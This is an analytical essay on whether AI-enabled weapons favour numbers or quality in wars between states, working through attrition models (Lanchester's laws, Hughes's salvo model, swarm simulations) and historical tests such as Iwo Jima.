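# Does advanced AI favour numbers or quality in war between states?

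## Numbers, quality and the ways AI changes each

Military planners can spend a limited budget on more weapons and soldiers or on better ones. A state that buys a few superior tanks instead of many adequate ones hopes to lose hardly any, because it has few to spare. In this setting, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that recognises objects, steers machines and sifts information for commanders. It makes cheap weapons accurate and good weapons better, and analysts disagree about whether numbers or quality gains more. They also disagree about whether large or small states benefit, a separate question that many writers treat as the same one.

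### The basic terms

*Quantity* is how many fighting units or munitions a side can deploy and replace. The Soviet Union had quantity in 1943, when its factories built 24,000 T-34 tanks. *Quality* is how much one unit achieves, which depends on how well it finds and hits targets, survives and works with other units. Bombing shows how much quality can improve. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) reports that fewer than a fifth of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. Today a guided bomb can hit one chosen part of a building. A *force multiplier* is anything that raises what each unit achieves without adding units, such as a cockpit display that shows a pilot where every nearby aircraft is.

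A weapon is *attritable* if it is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it. The Switchblade, a two-foot drone that a soldier flies into a target, is a clear example. It cost about $15,000 when Hammes (2020) described it in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*. The category has no clear upper limit. The Pentagon often uses the word but has never formally defined it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and the limit may differ between states because some can afford to lose far more than others.

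The *cost-exchange ratio* is what a defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz describes US Navy ships firing $2 million missiles at drones launched at them by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, so the ratio was between 40 and 100.

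These ruinous-looking cost ratios omit the value of the ship being defended. An interviewee in Breaking Defense's *Iran's targeting of our THAAD TPY-2 radars is a big freaking deal* (2026) put the objection as "cost versus value", the value being that of whatever the defender protects. Suppose a drone has an even chance of hitting a ship and would do $100 million of damage if it hit. A $2 million missile that stops the drone prevents $50 million of damage on average, so the captain should fire. The ratio does measure how long the defender can go on firing, which matters a great deal against an enemy with thousands of drones.

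### Why the United States chose quality

In the late 1970s the United States and its NATO allies faced the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, across a divided Germany. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon and later became defense secretary, recalled in a 1997 speech, *Perry on Precision Strike*, that the Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as NATO. According to figures that Perry (1980) gave the Senate in *The Department of Defense Statement on Technology and Military Manpower*, the Soviet Union had also invested $240 billion more than the United States in military equipment over the decade. To match it weapon for weapon, the United States would have had to roughly triple its output and then double its peacetime army to operate the new equipment, so manpower was as much of an obstacle as production.

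The Pentagon therefore set out to offset Soviet numbers with technology. Perry told the senators that, by a conventional estimate, a side outnumbered two to one in tanks needs tanks four times as effective (under the square law of attrition theory, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers). He proposed sensors that could watch enemy forces day and night, radio links that resist jamming, exact positioning, and missiles that guide themselves after launch, rather than tanks of that quality. The United States led by five to ten years in microelectronics and computers, so it could compete most cheaply there. Some of the gain would come from having greater numbers in the right place. Perry argued that a force with fewer aircraft overall need not have fewer in any given fight, provided its pilots know where everybody is. Another motive, a history of the strategy in War on the Rocks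 notes, was that stronger conventional forces would let NATO rely less on nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet attack.

Few states managed to follow the United States. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight technologies, from satellites to submarines, and found a strong American lead from at least the late 1980s. To imitate it, a state needed several of these technologies at once, a great deal of money, and highly trained people to make them work together. By their analysis, the lead probably discouraged some rivals from building similar forces and pushed others, including Iran, towards cheaper and less direct methods. But the scores measure how sophisticated each state's weapons were, not how many it had, so we cannot judge from them whether the American lead would have survived a long war. In exchange for that lead, the United States had a smaller force with fewer, more expensive weapons.

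### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks militaries no longer have to choose between accuracy and numbers. He uses the term *precise mass* for accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use in great numbers. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), he attributes this change to commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and the worldwide spread of guidance technology that is now some fifty years old. Hammes made much the same argument in 2020, using the term "mass precision". The standard example is Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that flies one way into its target. Russia has fired thousands at Ukraine, and Horowitz and Schwartz think they are cheap enough to be worth launching even if only 10 or 20 percent get through.

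Horowitz and Schwartz write that technology has "eroded the binary between scale and sophistication", but they don't claim that it has removed the choice between quantity and quality. Money spent on a submarine still cannot buy drones. They recommend combining a small number of stealthy aircraft and submarines that an enemy struggles to find with large numbers of attritable systems. A planner who chooses numbers today no longer gives up accuracy, but may well give up range, payload and the ability to survive. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) raises this doubt about using cheap American drones over the distances of the Pacific. Through Replicator, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of attritable systems by August 2025. By that summer it had fielded hundreds, according to a former defense official.

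### Four ways AI acts

AI raises a weapon's chance of hitting its target. A drone that depends on a radio link or satellite navigation may fail when the enemy jams them. Hammes identified two uses of AI that avoid this problem, navigating without GPS and recognising the target with the drone's own sensors. *Terminal guidance*, software that steers a weapon through its final approach without an operator, is the most limited form of such AI.

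Software that improves accuracy helps most where the weapon was inaccurate to begin with. If it halved the misses of a missile that hits 90 percent of the time and a drone that hits 30 percent of the time, the missile's hit rate would rise by about a twentieth, to 95 percent, while the drone's would more than double, to 65 percent. This is probably the simplest reason to expect AI to favour numbers. The effect is easy to overstate, because precise mass arrived largely without advanced AI. Horowitz remarks that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon, and most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot.

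AI can also replace the crew. Horowitz compares two American robot ships. The first, the lead vessel in a Navy programme for large ships that could sail with or without sailors, was priced at $500 million, partly because sailors need bunks, kitchens and heating. The second, the *Defiant*, is a test vessel with no room for people and cost about $25 million. This twentyfold gap overstates the saving, because the first ship was designed to displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons against the *Defiant*'s 240, and the $25 million excludes weapons and mission equipment. Per ton, the first ship's price was between two and five times the *Defiant*'s. That is still a large saving, and it doesn't include training. Hammes points out that an aircraft without a pilot needs no flying school, retention bonuses, health care or pension.

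However, some uncrewed vehicles still need a human operator. A pilot steers a small *FPV drone* by video link ("first-person view"), usually into the target, so an army can use only as many at once as it has pilots. Software that coordinates many units would lift that limit. In *swarming*, uncrewed systems divide tasks among themselves, and one person might direct fifty of them. The Congressional Research Service judges that this would probably need further advances in AI, networking or both, and it lists how many operators thousands of drones would require as an open question for Congress.

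AI also affects planning and production. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran, and AI tools helped them to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Faster planning strengthens a force that has weapons to fire, but it also uses up those weapons sooner, which makes production matter more. Horowitz expects AI to help with production too, through supply chains and procurement paperwork, but the evidence for this is thinner, and software cannot fix a shortage of explosives or motors. Hammes calculated in 2020 that a factory with 1,000 industrial 3D printers could make 100,000 drone bodies a day, but added that assembly and shipping would then become the bottleneck.

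### Software as a kind of quality

In most weapons, quality sits in each copy. Better armour means more steel or costlier steel on every tank, and the thousandth skilled pilot takes about as long to train as the first. Software behaves differently, because once engineers have written it they can load it onto every weapon at almost no extra cost. If the body, sensors and processor of a drone cost *h*, the software costs *F* to develop, and the factory builds *N* drones, then

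cost per drone = *h* + *F*/*N*.

A development bill of $100 million adds $100,000 to the cost of each drone if 1,000 are built, so the drone is no longer cheap. If a million are built, it adds only $100.

Software eases the trade-off between numbers and quality, most of all for the state that builds the most. This advantage to large producers gets too little attention because people tend to think of software as helping small states catch up. A small state can still benefit if it avoids paying the whole of *F* by buying the software, adapting commercial code or receiving it from an ally. Horowitz argues that pioneers keep their lead longest in technologies, such as stealth, that are expensive, complicated and of no commercial use. AI has an enormous civilian market, so by his argument a lead in it may be harder to keep. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, likewise expect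 powerful models to become ubiquitous, and conclude that the advantage will lie in gathering data and getting models into working military systems.

Two things limit the copying. First, each weapon must carry hardware able to run the program. The Lancet, a Russian attack drone, tracks targets with a computing module from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Second, the copies share the same faults, so a decoy that fools one drone will fool all of them until engineers send out a correction. This makes *F* a recurring cost in a long war.

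### Three levels at which numbers matter

In a *battle*, the number of units that meet at one place and time can matter. Twenty drones may exhaust a ship's defences if they arrive together, but would not if they arrived one by one.

They can matter in the *war of production*, where what counts is replacement. Mike Benitez, a defence executive whom Horowitz quotes, defines affordable mass as "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur." At Kursk in 1943 the Soviets lost over 6,000 armoured vehicles and the Germans 1,612, yet an essay from the Hoover Institution holds that industry decided the matter, setting the year's 24,000 T-34s against only 1,800 German Panthers. (Germany built other tanks as well, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.)

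Numbers can also mean the *size of the state*, measured by its people, factories and income. A larger state can usually produce more, and producing more usually helps in battle, but neither is guaranteed. When Horowitz and Schwartz wrote, Ukraine could already make four million drones a year, though its economy ranked about 57th in the world.

This is why "many cheap weapons win" does not imply "the larger state wins". The first statement is about how to spend a given sum, and the second is about who has the larger sum. Imagine a small state with a military budget of 1 and a large one with a budget of 4, and suppose that cheap weapons deliver five times as much fighting power per dollar as costly ones. Multiplying budget by power per dollar gives four cases:

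| | Large state buys costly weapons | Large state buys cheap weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Small state buys costly weapons** | small 1, large 4 | small 1, large 20 |
| **Small state buys cheap weapons** | small 5, large 4 | small 5, large 20 |

A small state gains an advantage only if it has switched to cheap weapons and its larger opponent has not. Once both buy them, the larger state has the advantage again. How long the small state's advantage lasts therefore depends on how fast a large military can change its habits, and the Replicator programme suggests that this may take years. Quality did not favour small states after the 1970s either, because the United States was best able to afford it.

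Size is also relative to the opponent, and the side with fewer forces may be the one that seeks mass. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that large quantities of attritable systems could let the United States defeat a major power that has more forces than it does.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that AI helps smaller, technologically advanced states. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security comes close to this view, writing that affordable drones and AI give smaller states and nonstate groups the chance to "punch above their weight" (Scharre 2026). The technology costs less than it used to, commercial firms sell much of it, and a state that only wants to stop an invader does not need to match everything the invader has.

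AI may also help mass producers, the states whose main advantage is the volume of weapons they can build. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder military power, and thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot parts. A small country that assembles a million drones from imported motors can sustain those numbers only while the exporter keeps supplying it.

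If AI favours smaller advanced states, they should keep holding off larger opponents even after those opponents have adopted the same cheap weapons, and better software should continue to make up for their lower output. If AI favours mass producers, a small state's early success should fade as its enemy's factories catch up, and results should follow monthly production more closely than technical skill. Evidence from the opening months of a war cannot show which is true, because the small state could do well at first in either case.

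Other cases are hard to interpret for different reasons. Iran is smaller than the United States but not more advanced, so whatever it achieved with cheap drones is evidence for the value of cheap weapons but little evidence about small, advanced states. Ukraine has had foreign money and parts, so its output is a poor guide to what a country of its size could do alone. Commentators have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that some called the Iran war the first "AI war", with American and Israeli software at its centre, while others saw it as a success for a weaker state's cheap drones.

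## How attrition models weigh numbers against quality

A state that replaces many adequate tanks with a few superior ones needs to know how much better the new ones must be. This can be calculated with attrition models, which are equations for how fast two forces destroy each other. The answer depends on how the forces fight. A tank that replaces two must be four times as lethal in some kinds of combat but only twice as lethal in others, and for missile combat there is no single figure. The equations don't include factories or populations, so they bear mainly on whether many cheap weapons beat a few costly ones. A state's size affects the results only through the number of units it can afford.

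### Aimed fire and the square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known attrition equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). J. V. Chase, an American naval officer, had worked out similar ones for gunnery in 1902, and M. Osipov, a Russian, did so in 1915.

Suppose that one side has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and the other has *B* units, each of which destroys *b*. If every unit always has a target in view, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

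d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves d*A*/d*B* = *bB*/*aA*, which rearranges to *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides gives

*aA*² − *bB*² = constant.

The left-hand side never changes sign, so if it starts positive, only *B* can reach zero, as MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*. A side's fighting strength is therefore its lethality times the square of its numbers, which is called the *square law*. Numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and halves the share of it that each enemy shot destroys.

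If 401 ordinary units fight 200 that are four times as lethal, the ordinary force has a strength of 401², or 160,801, and the better force has 4 × 200², or 160,000. The ordinary force wins with about 28 units left, which is the square root of the difference, 801. With 400 ordinary units, the strengths would be equal and neither side would win.

The result depends on all 401 fighting at once. If the better force can fight 200 of them first and then the other 201, it destroys the first group with 173 of its own units left and the second with 141 left. MacKay works through a similar case and compares it to Hannibal's tactics at Cannae. A small force of good units should therefore try to keep the enemy from using all its units at once, while a large force should get all its units into the fight quickly.

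### Area fire, duels and the linear law

Gunners who cannot see their targets shell the area where they believe the enemy to be. A shell is then more likely to hit something when more enemy units are in the area, so a side's losses grow with its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

This time the division leaves d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*, and integrating gives

*aA* − *bB* = constant.

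Under the *linear law*, a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by its numbers, rather than by the square of its numbers. A larger force still fires more shots, but it also offers more targets, so one advantage of size disappears.

Lanchester used the same law for hand-to-hand fighting. When spearmen meet in a narrow pass, the larger army's surplus men wait behind the front rank, and each side's losses per duel depend only on how good the fighters are. Under these conditions, the force of 401 has a strength of 401 and the force of 200 has a strength of 800, so the smaller force wins with about 100 units left.

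### What equal budgets buy

Suppose that a cheap unit costs 1 and a good unit costs *c*. The same budget buys *N* cheap units or *N*/*c* good ones. Let *L* be the lethality ratio, which is how many times faster a good unit destroys cheap units than a cheap unit destroys good ones. Under the square law the good force wins if

*L* × (*N*/*c*)² > *N*², that is, if *L* > *c*².

Under the linear law, the side with fewer, more expensive units wins if *L* × *N*/*c* > *N*, which simplifies to *L* > *c*. If each of its units costs ten times as much, each must therefore be more than ten times as lethal, compared with more than a hundred times under the square law.

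The square-law condition is easier to meet than it looks, because protection counts towards *L* as well as firepower. A tank that destroys enemies twice as fast and also takes twice as long to destroy has a lethality ratio of four. Hughes (1992) recounts in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that Chase had reached this rule in 1902. A navy that builds one ship instead of two must make it twice as strong in both attack and defence just to match the two.

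Chase thought a ship twice the size could carry twice the guns, but doubted that it would be twice as hard to put out of action. Later damage records support him. Hughes cites an analysis by Richard Humphrey which found that putting large ships out of action took strikingly little extra ordnance for their size. So a costlier ship's protection probably doesn't rise in proportion to its price, and the ship must make up the difference with much better weapons or sensors.

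If two states buy identical hardware and one has four times the budget, the smaller needs software or crews good enough to make each unit 16 times as lethal to match the larger under the square law, and four times as lethal under the linear law. Under the square law, the smaller state also gains more from buying equally lethal weapons at a fifth of the price than from buying weapons five times as lethal at the old price. With a quarter of its opponent's budget, the lower price would give it five units for every four of the enemy's, a strength of 25 against 16. The more lethal weapons would give it one unit for every four, a strength of 5 against 16, and it would lose. Under the linear law the two purchases are equally good.

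Many cheap drones are munitions rather than fighting units in Lanchester's sense. The square law gives the larger side a growing advantage because its survivors keep shooting, but a drone that flies into its target can't attack again. Buyers should therefore compare it with other munitions in proportion to its price. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis 2025), Colonel Erik Davis of the US Army calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones, which would achieve 13 hits to the missile's one even if only one drone in ten succeeded. This linear calculation is fair, but it leaves out the pilots, who are fighting units, and the number of drones they can fly before the tanks arrive.

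### Missile salvoes and the threshold

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire in which each round does a little damage. Missiles arrive in a few large volleys, each one can do great damage, and the defender can shoot them down. Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, described such exchanges as pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition, in laws that the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) published. Hughes, a retired Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the standard model. For each salvo,

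losses = (enemy shots on target − own interceptions) / staying power.

Shots and interceptions are totals for the whole force. *Staying power* is the number of hits needed to put one unit out of action. At sea, this is a quarter to a half of the number needed to sink a ship. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the size of the force.

In a hypothetical battle, five good ships meet ten cheap ones, and both sides fire at once. Each good ship has 6 accurate shots, 3 interceptions and a staying power of 2 hits. Each cheap ship has 2 shots, 1 interception and a staying power of 1 hit. The cheap ships fire 20 shots, the good ships intercept 15, and the remaining 5 hits put 2.5 good ships out of action, half the force. The good ships fire 30 shots, the cheap ships intercept 10, and the remaining 20 hits are twice as many as needed to destroy all ten cheap ships.

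Against twenty cheap ships the same five do far worse. They face 40 shots, stop 15, and take 25 hits when 10 would finish them. Their own 30 shots meet 20 interceptions, so ten of the twenty cheap ships survive. Other numbers give the following results:

| Cheap ships | Shots at the good ships | Good ships lost, of 5 | Cheap ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
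| 13 | 26 | 5 | 13 |
| 16 | 32 | 5 | 14 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 5 | 0 |

Seven cheap ships achieve nothing because they have only 14 shots and the defence can stop 15. Thirteen ships are enough to destroy the entire good force. Under Lanchester's laws each extra unit helps somewhat, but in a salvo exchange extra ships add almost nothing to the attack until the defence is saturated, and then they add a great deal. The cheap side also reaches a defensive threshold at thirty ships, when it can stop every missile fired at it and loses nothing.

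At equal budgets, these figures limit how much more a good ship can cost than a cheap one and still be the better buy. Five good ships beat the ten cheap ones they face if a good ship costs twice as much, but they lose to twenty if it costs four times as much. Between two and a half and three times the price, the two sides wipe each other out.

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat used to evaluate their staying power*, concluded that superior numbers were the most consistently useful advantage a force could have. If one fleet has twice as many ships, the other needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power to reach parity. Chase's gunnery rule required two doublings rather than three. When Hughes varied the other attributes, he found no consistent preference for any of them. For example, an extra interceptor might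 be decisive in one match-up but useless in another.

Yet the larger side can gain less than the square law predicts. Hughes considers three aircraft carriers against two, with each carrier's aircraft able to disable one enemy carrier, roughly the rate of 1942. Under continuous fire, the three would win and lose the equivalent of 0.76 of a carrier. If both sides launch at once, the three lose two carriers, because the losing side launches its full strike before it is hit. A side that strikes first avoids the enemy's full strike, which matters for deterrence. Without strong defences, then, a simultaneous exchange of salvoes produces results close to those of the linear law.

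### Where AI enters the equations

Each use of AI changes a different term:

| Use of AI | In Lanchester's equations | In the salvo model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Raises lethality | Puts more shots on target |
| Finding and recognising targets | Raises lethality, and can turn area fire into aimed fire | Raises the scouting multiplier |
| One operator directing many drones | Puts more units into the fight | Brings more shots in together |
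| Faster control of guns and interceptors | Lowers the enemy's lethality | Adds interceptions |
| Removing the crew | Buys more units for the same money | Buys more units for the same money |

The *scouting multiplier* comes from a fuller version of the salvo model, in which Hughes multiplies a force's shots by a number between 0 and 1 for how well it has located and assigned its targets. Similar multipliers cover readiness and training. None can exceed 1, so in this framework better software cannot raise a weapon above its designed performance. It can only recover performance lost to poor information and human error, so the forces losing the most have the most to gain.

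Better accuracy has a similar effect. If software halves the misses of both the 90 percent missile and the 30 percent drone described earlier, the missile's hit rate falls from 3 times the drone's to about 1.5 times. Under the square law, if the two are otherwise alike, a buyer who would have paid up to 1.7 times the drone's price for the missile should now pay no more than 1.2 times.

In a salvo exchange, the value of an improvement depends on how close the forces are to a threshold. Suppose AI gives each of the ten cheap ships three accurate shots instead of two. They now destroy all five good ships rather than half of them. If AI instead gives each good ship a fourth interception, the five ships stop all 20 of the original shots and none is lost. But four interceptions each would not save any of the good ships from twenty cheap ones. For any to survive that attack, each good ship would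 need seven interceptions, more than double the original three. A defender can offset a modest increase in numbers with better software, but offsetting a doubling is much harder.

AI does little to improve staying power, which comes mostly from armour, internal layout and size. Hughes thought weak staying power was the most likely cause of the unstable results he found, in which the stronger side may not win. Software that adds hitting power to ships without making them tougher should make such results more common.

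### Shared targeting and dispersal

The square law holds only if each unit can reach an enemy and switches to a new target as soon as its current one is out of action, but real forces waste fire. Cares tested the salvo model that Hughes describes by running 275 battles in a naval wargame, with about 1,900 missiles. Cares traced much of the difference between the results and the model's predictions to ships firing at the same targets and to missiles being spread badly among targets. Drones that cannot communicate can waste fire in the same way, for example when three of them dive on one truck and none on the next.

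Software that assigns targets across a whole force reduces this waste, and can also get shots through a defence that would otherwise stop them. The seven cheap ships in the table failed because they spread their 14 shots over five targets, each able to stop three. If each good ship can defend only itself, five shots are enough to disable one, so concentrating the same 14 would disable two ships and damage a third. The defenders can counter this by linking their own systems so that any ship can intercept a missile aimed at another, which restores the pool of 15 interceptions and defeats the attack.

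I would expect shared targeting to help the more numerous side most, because that side has more trouble using all its units.

MacKay considers a small, technologically superior force fighting a very large one. The small force can find targets everywhere and kills at its full rate, while most of the large force cannot yet find anyone to shoot at. The early part of the battle therefore follows something like the linear law, and the small force may win a fight that it would lose under the square law. Coordination software that lets the large force's waiting units join in moves the battle back towards the square law.

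Dispersal and concealment work in the other direction. MacKay's example is a tank force that spreads out along the edge of a wood, so that the enemy must shell the whole wood. Area fire becomes less effective as the area grows, and the linear law applies to the enemy's fire. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* discusses a missile battle between a fleet and truck-mounted launchers on land. The trucks have little staying power and no interceptors, but the fleet knows only roughly where they are, so hiding can replace armour for a cheap weapon.

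Whether AI helps the side that hides is therefore an open question, and the answer depends largely on which side can find the other. If software can spot trucks under trees in drone video, aimed fire replaces area fire, and a scattered force is vulnerable because the enemy can destroy it piece by piece. If only one side has this ability, that side can aim at individual targets while its opponent still has to shell whole areas of woodland.

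Davis argues that both sets of equations apply on a battlefield full of drones, but in different places. When forces are out of direct contact but can still see and strike each other, drones behave like salvoes and troops should disperse. To take an objective, troops must still concentrate, as Lanchester's square law implies, and then scatter again before the drones arrive. This division is sensible, but the advice to disperse depends on weak defences. Hughes found that when defenders can stop much of an incoming salvo, concentration makes sense again, because ships that stay together can pool their interceptors. Cheap and effective interceptors would therefore weaken Davis's case for dispersal.

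### Swarms against layered defences

*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026), from the US Military Academy at West Point, represents distance, which the Lanchester and Hughes models leave out. In it, a swarm flies along a line towards a target. The defence has a fixed part, such as a gun battery, and a mobile part, a group of drones that flies out to meet the swarm and then chases it. The attackers do not shoot back. The equations track the density of each force at each point on the line as it moves, spreads out and comes within range.

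With equal firepower and range, the fixed defence alone let about 55 percent of the swarm through, and the mobile defence alone about 10 percent. The mobile defence did better because its drones keep firing as they pursue the swarm, whereas the swarm flies past the fixed battery and out of its range. In another set of runs, the researchers held total firepower constant and looked for ways to destroy 95 percent of the attackers. A defence with four-fifths of its firepower in mobile drones could do this with a short-range battery, while a purely fixed defence needed a battery with about seven times that range.

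These runs gave the mobile defenders unlimited ammunition. The researchers then modelled defenders that are destroyed when they attack, as interceptors are when they ram their targets. With unlimited range and no fixed defence, the linear law reappears, and destroying each attacker uses up a constant number of interceptors. That number and the relative prices set the cost-exchange ratio. If it takes two interceptors to stop one drone and each costs half as much as the drone, the ratio is 1. Better guidance improves the ratio by reducing the number of interceptors per kill, but a larger force gains no squared advantage, so prices and production decide a long campaign.

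Adding a fixed defence with half the total firepower changes this considerably. If one interceptor is lost for each attacker the interceptors kill, about 57 percent of the interceptors are left at the end, because the fixed defence kills some of the attackers. Interceptors that meet the swarm early have longer to attack it, but those that wait face a swarm that the fixed defence has already thinned.

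Randow and colleagues present these results as illustrations and have not fitted the model to combat data. The advantage of the mobile defence also depends on the assumption that the defending drones can fly as fast as the attackers and always know where the swarm is. A defender with poor tracking would not have this advantage. The model is better evidence for the value of staying in contact with a swarm than for any particular mix of guns and drones.

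In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) describe a Naval Postgraduate School simulation in which an attacking swarm heads for a valuable target, a defending swarm tries to stop it, and both sides can shoot. They varied the swarms' numbers, rates of fire and weapon ranges. The attackers' effective strength rose in proportion to their numbers, but only as about the 0.6 power of their advantage in rate of fire, so doubling their rate of fire raised their strength by about half. A side with half as many drones would need about 3.2 times the rate of fire to compensate, which falls between the 2 times required by the linear law and the 4 times required by the square law.

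Clark and colleagues also found sharp break points at which adding defenders took the attackers from nearly all surviving to nearly none, much as in the salvo model.

If the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the defence needed 10 to 100 times as many defenders, probably because the attackers steered around them. No realistic purchase of extra drones makes up for that, so greater numbers helped only once the defenders met a minimum level of quality.

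Such findings depend on how the modeller sets up the fight. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three versions of one model, in which drones defend a target against 50 attackers with longer-range weapons. One version requires 21 defenders, and the others require about 52 and 65. In the version that requires 21, destroyed defenders continue to divert attackers.

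### Objections to the square law

In 1987, in the journal *International Security*, John Lepingwell and Thomas Homer-Dixon each criticised how analysts used Lanchester's work. MacKay discusses both criticisms.

Homer-Dixon's article describes what its title calls a common misapplication of the law. Analysts often give each weapon a score, add up the scores and square the total. In MacKay's example, an army has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank counts as 30 soldiers. That makes 1,600 "units" and a strength of 1,600², or 2.56 million. But this squares the quality of the tanks along with their number, and the law squares only numbers. The army actually has 1,020 units with an average effectiveness of about 1.57, so its strength is 1.57 × 1,020², or about 1.63 million. The mistake inflates the figure by 57 percent, and it always favours quality. Someone who rates an AI-guided drone as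 worth five ordinary ones and then squares the total makes the same error.

MacKay offers a partial reply, showing that the choice of unit doesn't affect who wins as long as the modeller adjusts everything to match. The modeller can count platoons instead of soldiers because a platoon has more firepower and is also harder to destroy. By the same reasoning, a tank can count as 30 soldiers if it has the firepower of 30 and takes as much fire to destroy. The method fails when the modeller scores units on firepower alone.

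Lepingwell pointed out that Lanchester had mishandled forces of mixed quality. The correct strength is the average effectiveness of all the units times the square of their total number. Suppose a force has 100 good units with an effectiveness of 4, for a strength of 40,000. Adding 100 cheap units with an effectiveness of 1 lowers the average to 2.5 but doubles the numbers, so strength rises to 100,000. The cheap units alone would have a strength of 10,000. Even adding 100 decoys that cannot shoot would raise the original force's strength to 80,000, because they draw half the enemy's fire. This supports buying a mixture of costly and cheap systems, as Horowitz and Schwartz recommend. But the benefit depends on the enemy spreading its fire evenly, and software that could distinguish decoys from real weapons would remove most of it.

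These two criticisms concern only how the square law is used. Joshua Epstein, in *The Calculus of Conventional War*, rejects Lanchester's equations themselves as a fundamentally implausible picture of combat and proposes different ones. In *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) describe an obvious fault in the aimed-fire equations. If the calculation continues after one army reaches zero, that army's size becomes negative and the winner starts to grow. This happens because the equations assume that losses do not depend on how many targets remain, so the last ten soldiers die as fast as the first ten, whereas real shooters take longer to find the last few. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* adds that the models work best when the two sides' weapons are roughly equal, which seriously limits their use for comparing a cheap drone with a costly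 warship.

MacKay defends simple models because they make their assumptions visible, which prompts careful thought about the conditions of a fight. Hughes holds that no combat model, however detailed, can forecast a battle, because nobody knows beforehand who will be surprised or how many shots will hit. He uses his equations only to compare forces of equal cost. They are good enough to show that numbers count for more when everyone can shoot at once, and that a defence can fail suddenly. A planner cannot use them to work out whether a costly weapon must be *c* or *c*² times as lethal in the next war, since that depends on what kind of fighting the war turns out to involve.

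## What recorded battles and wars show

A costly weapon must perform far better to be worth its price under the square law than under the linear law. Researchers have searched battle records since the 1950s to see which law holds, but they have had little data. Few battles have daily figures for strength and losses, and fewer still have them for both sides. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, count more than 700 theoretical developments of Lanchester's equations but no successful validation for a complex land battle. Studies of whole wars have larger samples, but they measure states rather than weapons.

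### A general equation for the tests

Most of the tests use an equation that includes both laws as special cases. Bracken (1995) introduced it in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*:

d*A*/d*t* = −*b* × *B*^*p* × *A*^*q*

Side *A*'s losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to the power *p* and on its own numbers raised to the power *q*. In the square law, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and in the linear law both are 1. Researchers also test a *logarithmic law*, in which *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. Each side then loses a fixed fraction of its force per day whatever the enemy's size, as it might from disease or desertion.

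MacKay shows that a force's strength in this model is lethality × numbers^(1 + *p* − *q*). The exponent is 2 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 0 for the logarithmic law. On an equal budget, a weapon that costs *c* times as much must therefore be more than *c*^(1 + *p* − *q*) times as lethal to produce the stronger force.

The usual measure of fit is R², which compares a model's errors with the errors from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

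### Iwo Jima

J. H. Engel published one of the first tests of the square law in 1954, using American records from Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that US forces took from Japan in February and March 1945. About 73,000 Americans landed within a week, against 21,500 defenders. Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he assumed that no defenders were left at the end and used the law to reconstruct their daily numbers. He estimated that each defender put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American 0.0106 defenders.

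The defenders were thus about five times as effective per man, but they still lost. The Americans had 3.4 times as many men. Under the square law, that ratio is squared, giving them an advantage of 11.5, more than twice the defenders' advantage in effectiveness.

Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel’s Verification of Lanchester’s Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the analysis with over 10,000 pairs of exponents. The best pair was *p* = 1.05 and *q* = 0, almost exactly the square law, with an R² of 0.99. The R² was 0.94 for the logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”*, found that revised figures for the battle also fit Lanchester's equations closely.

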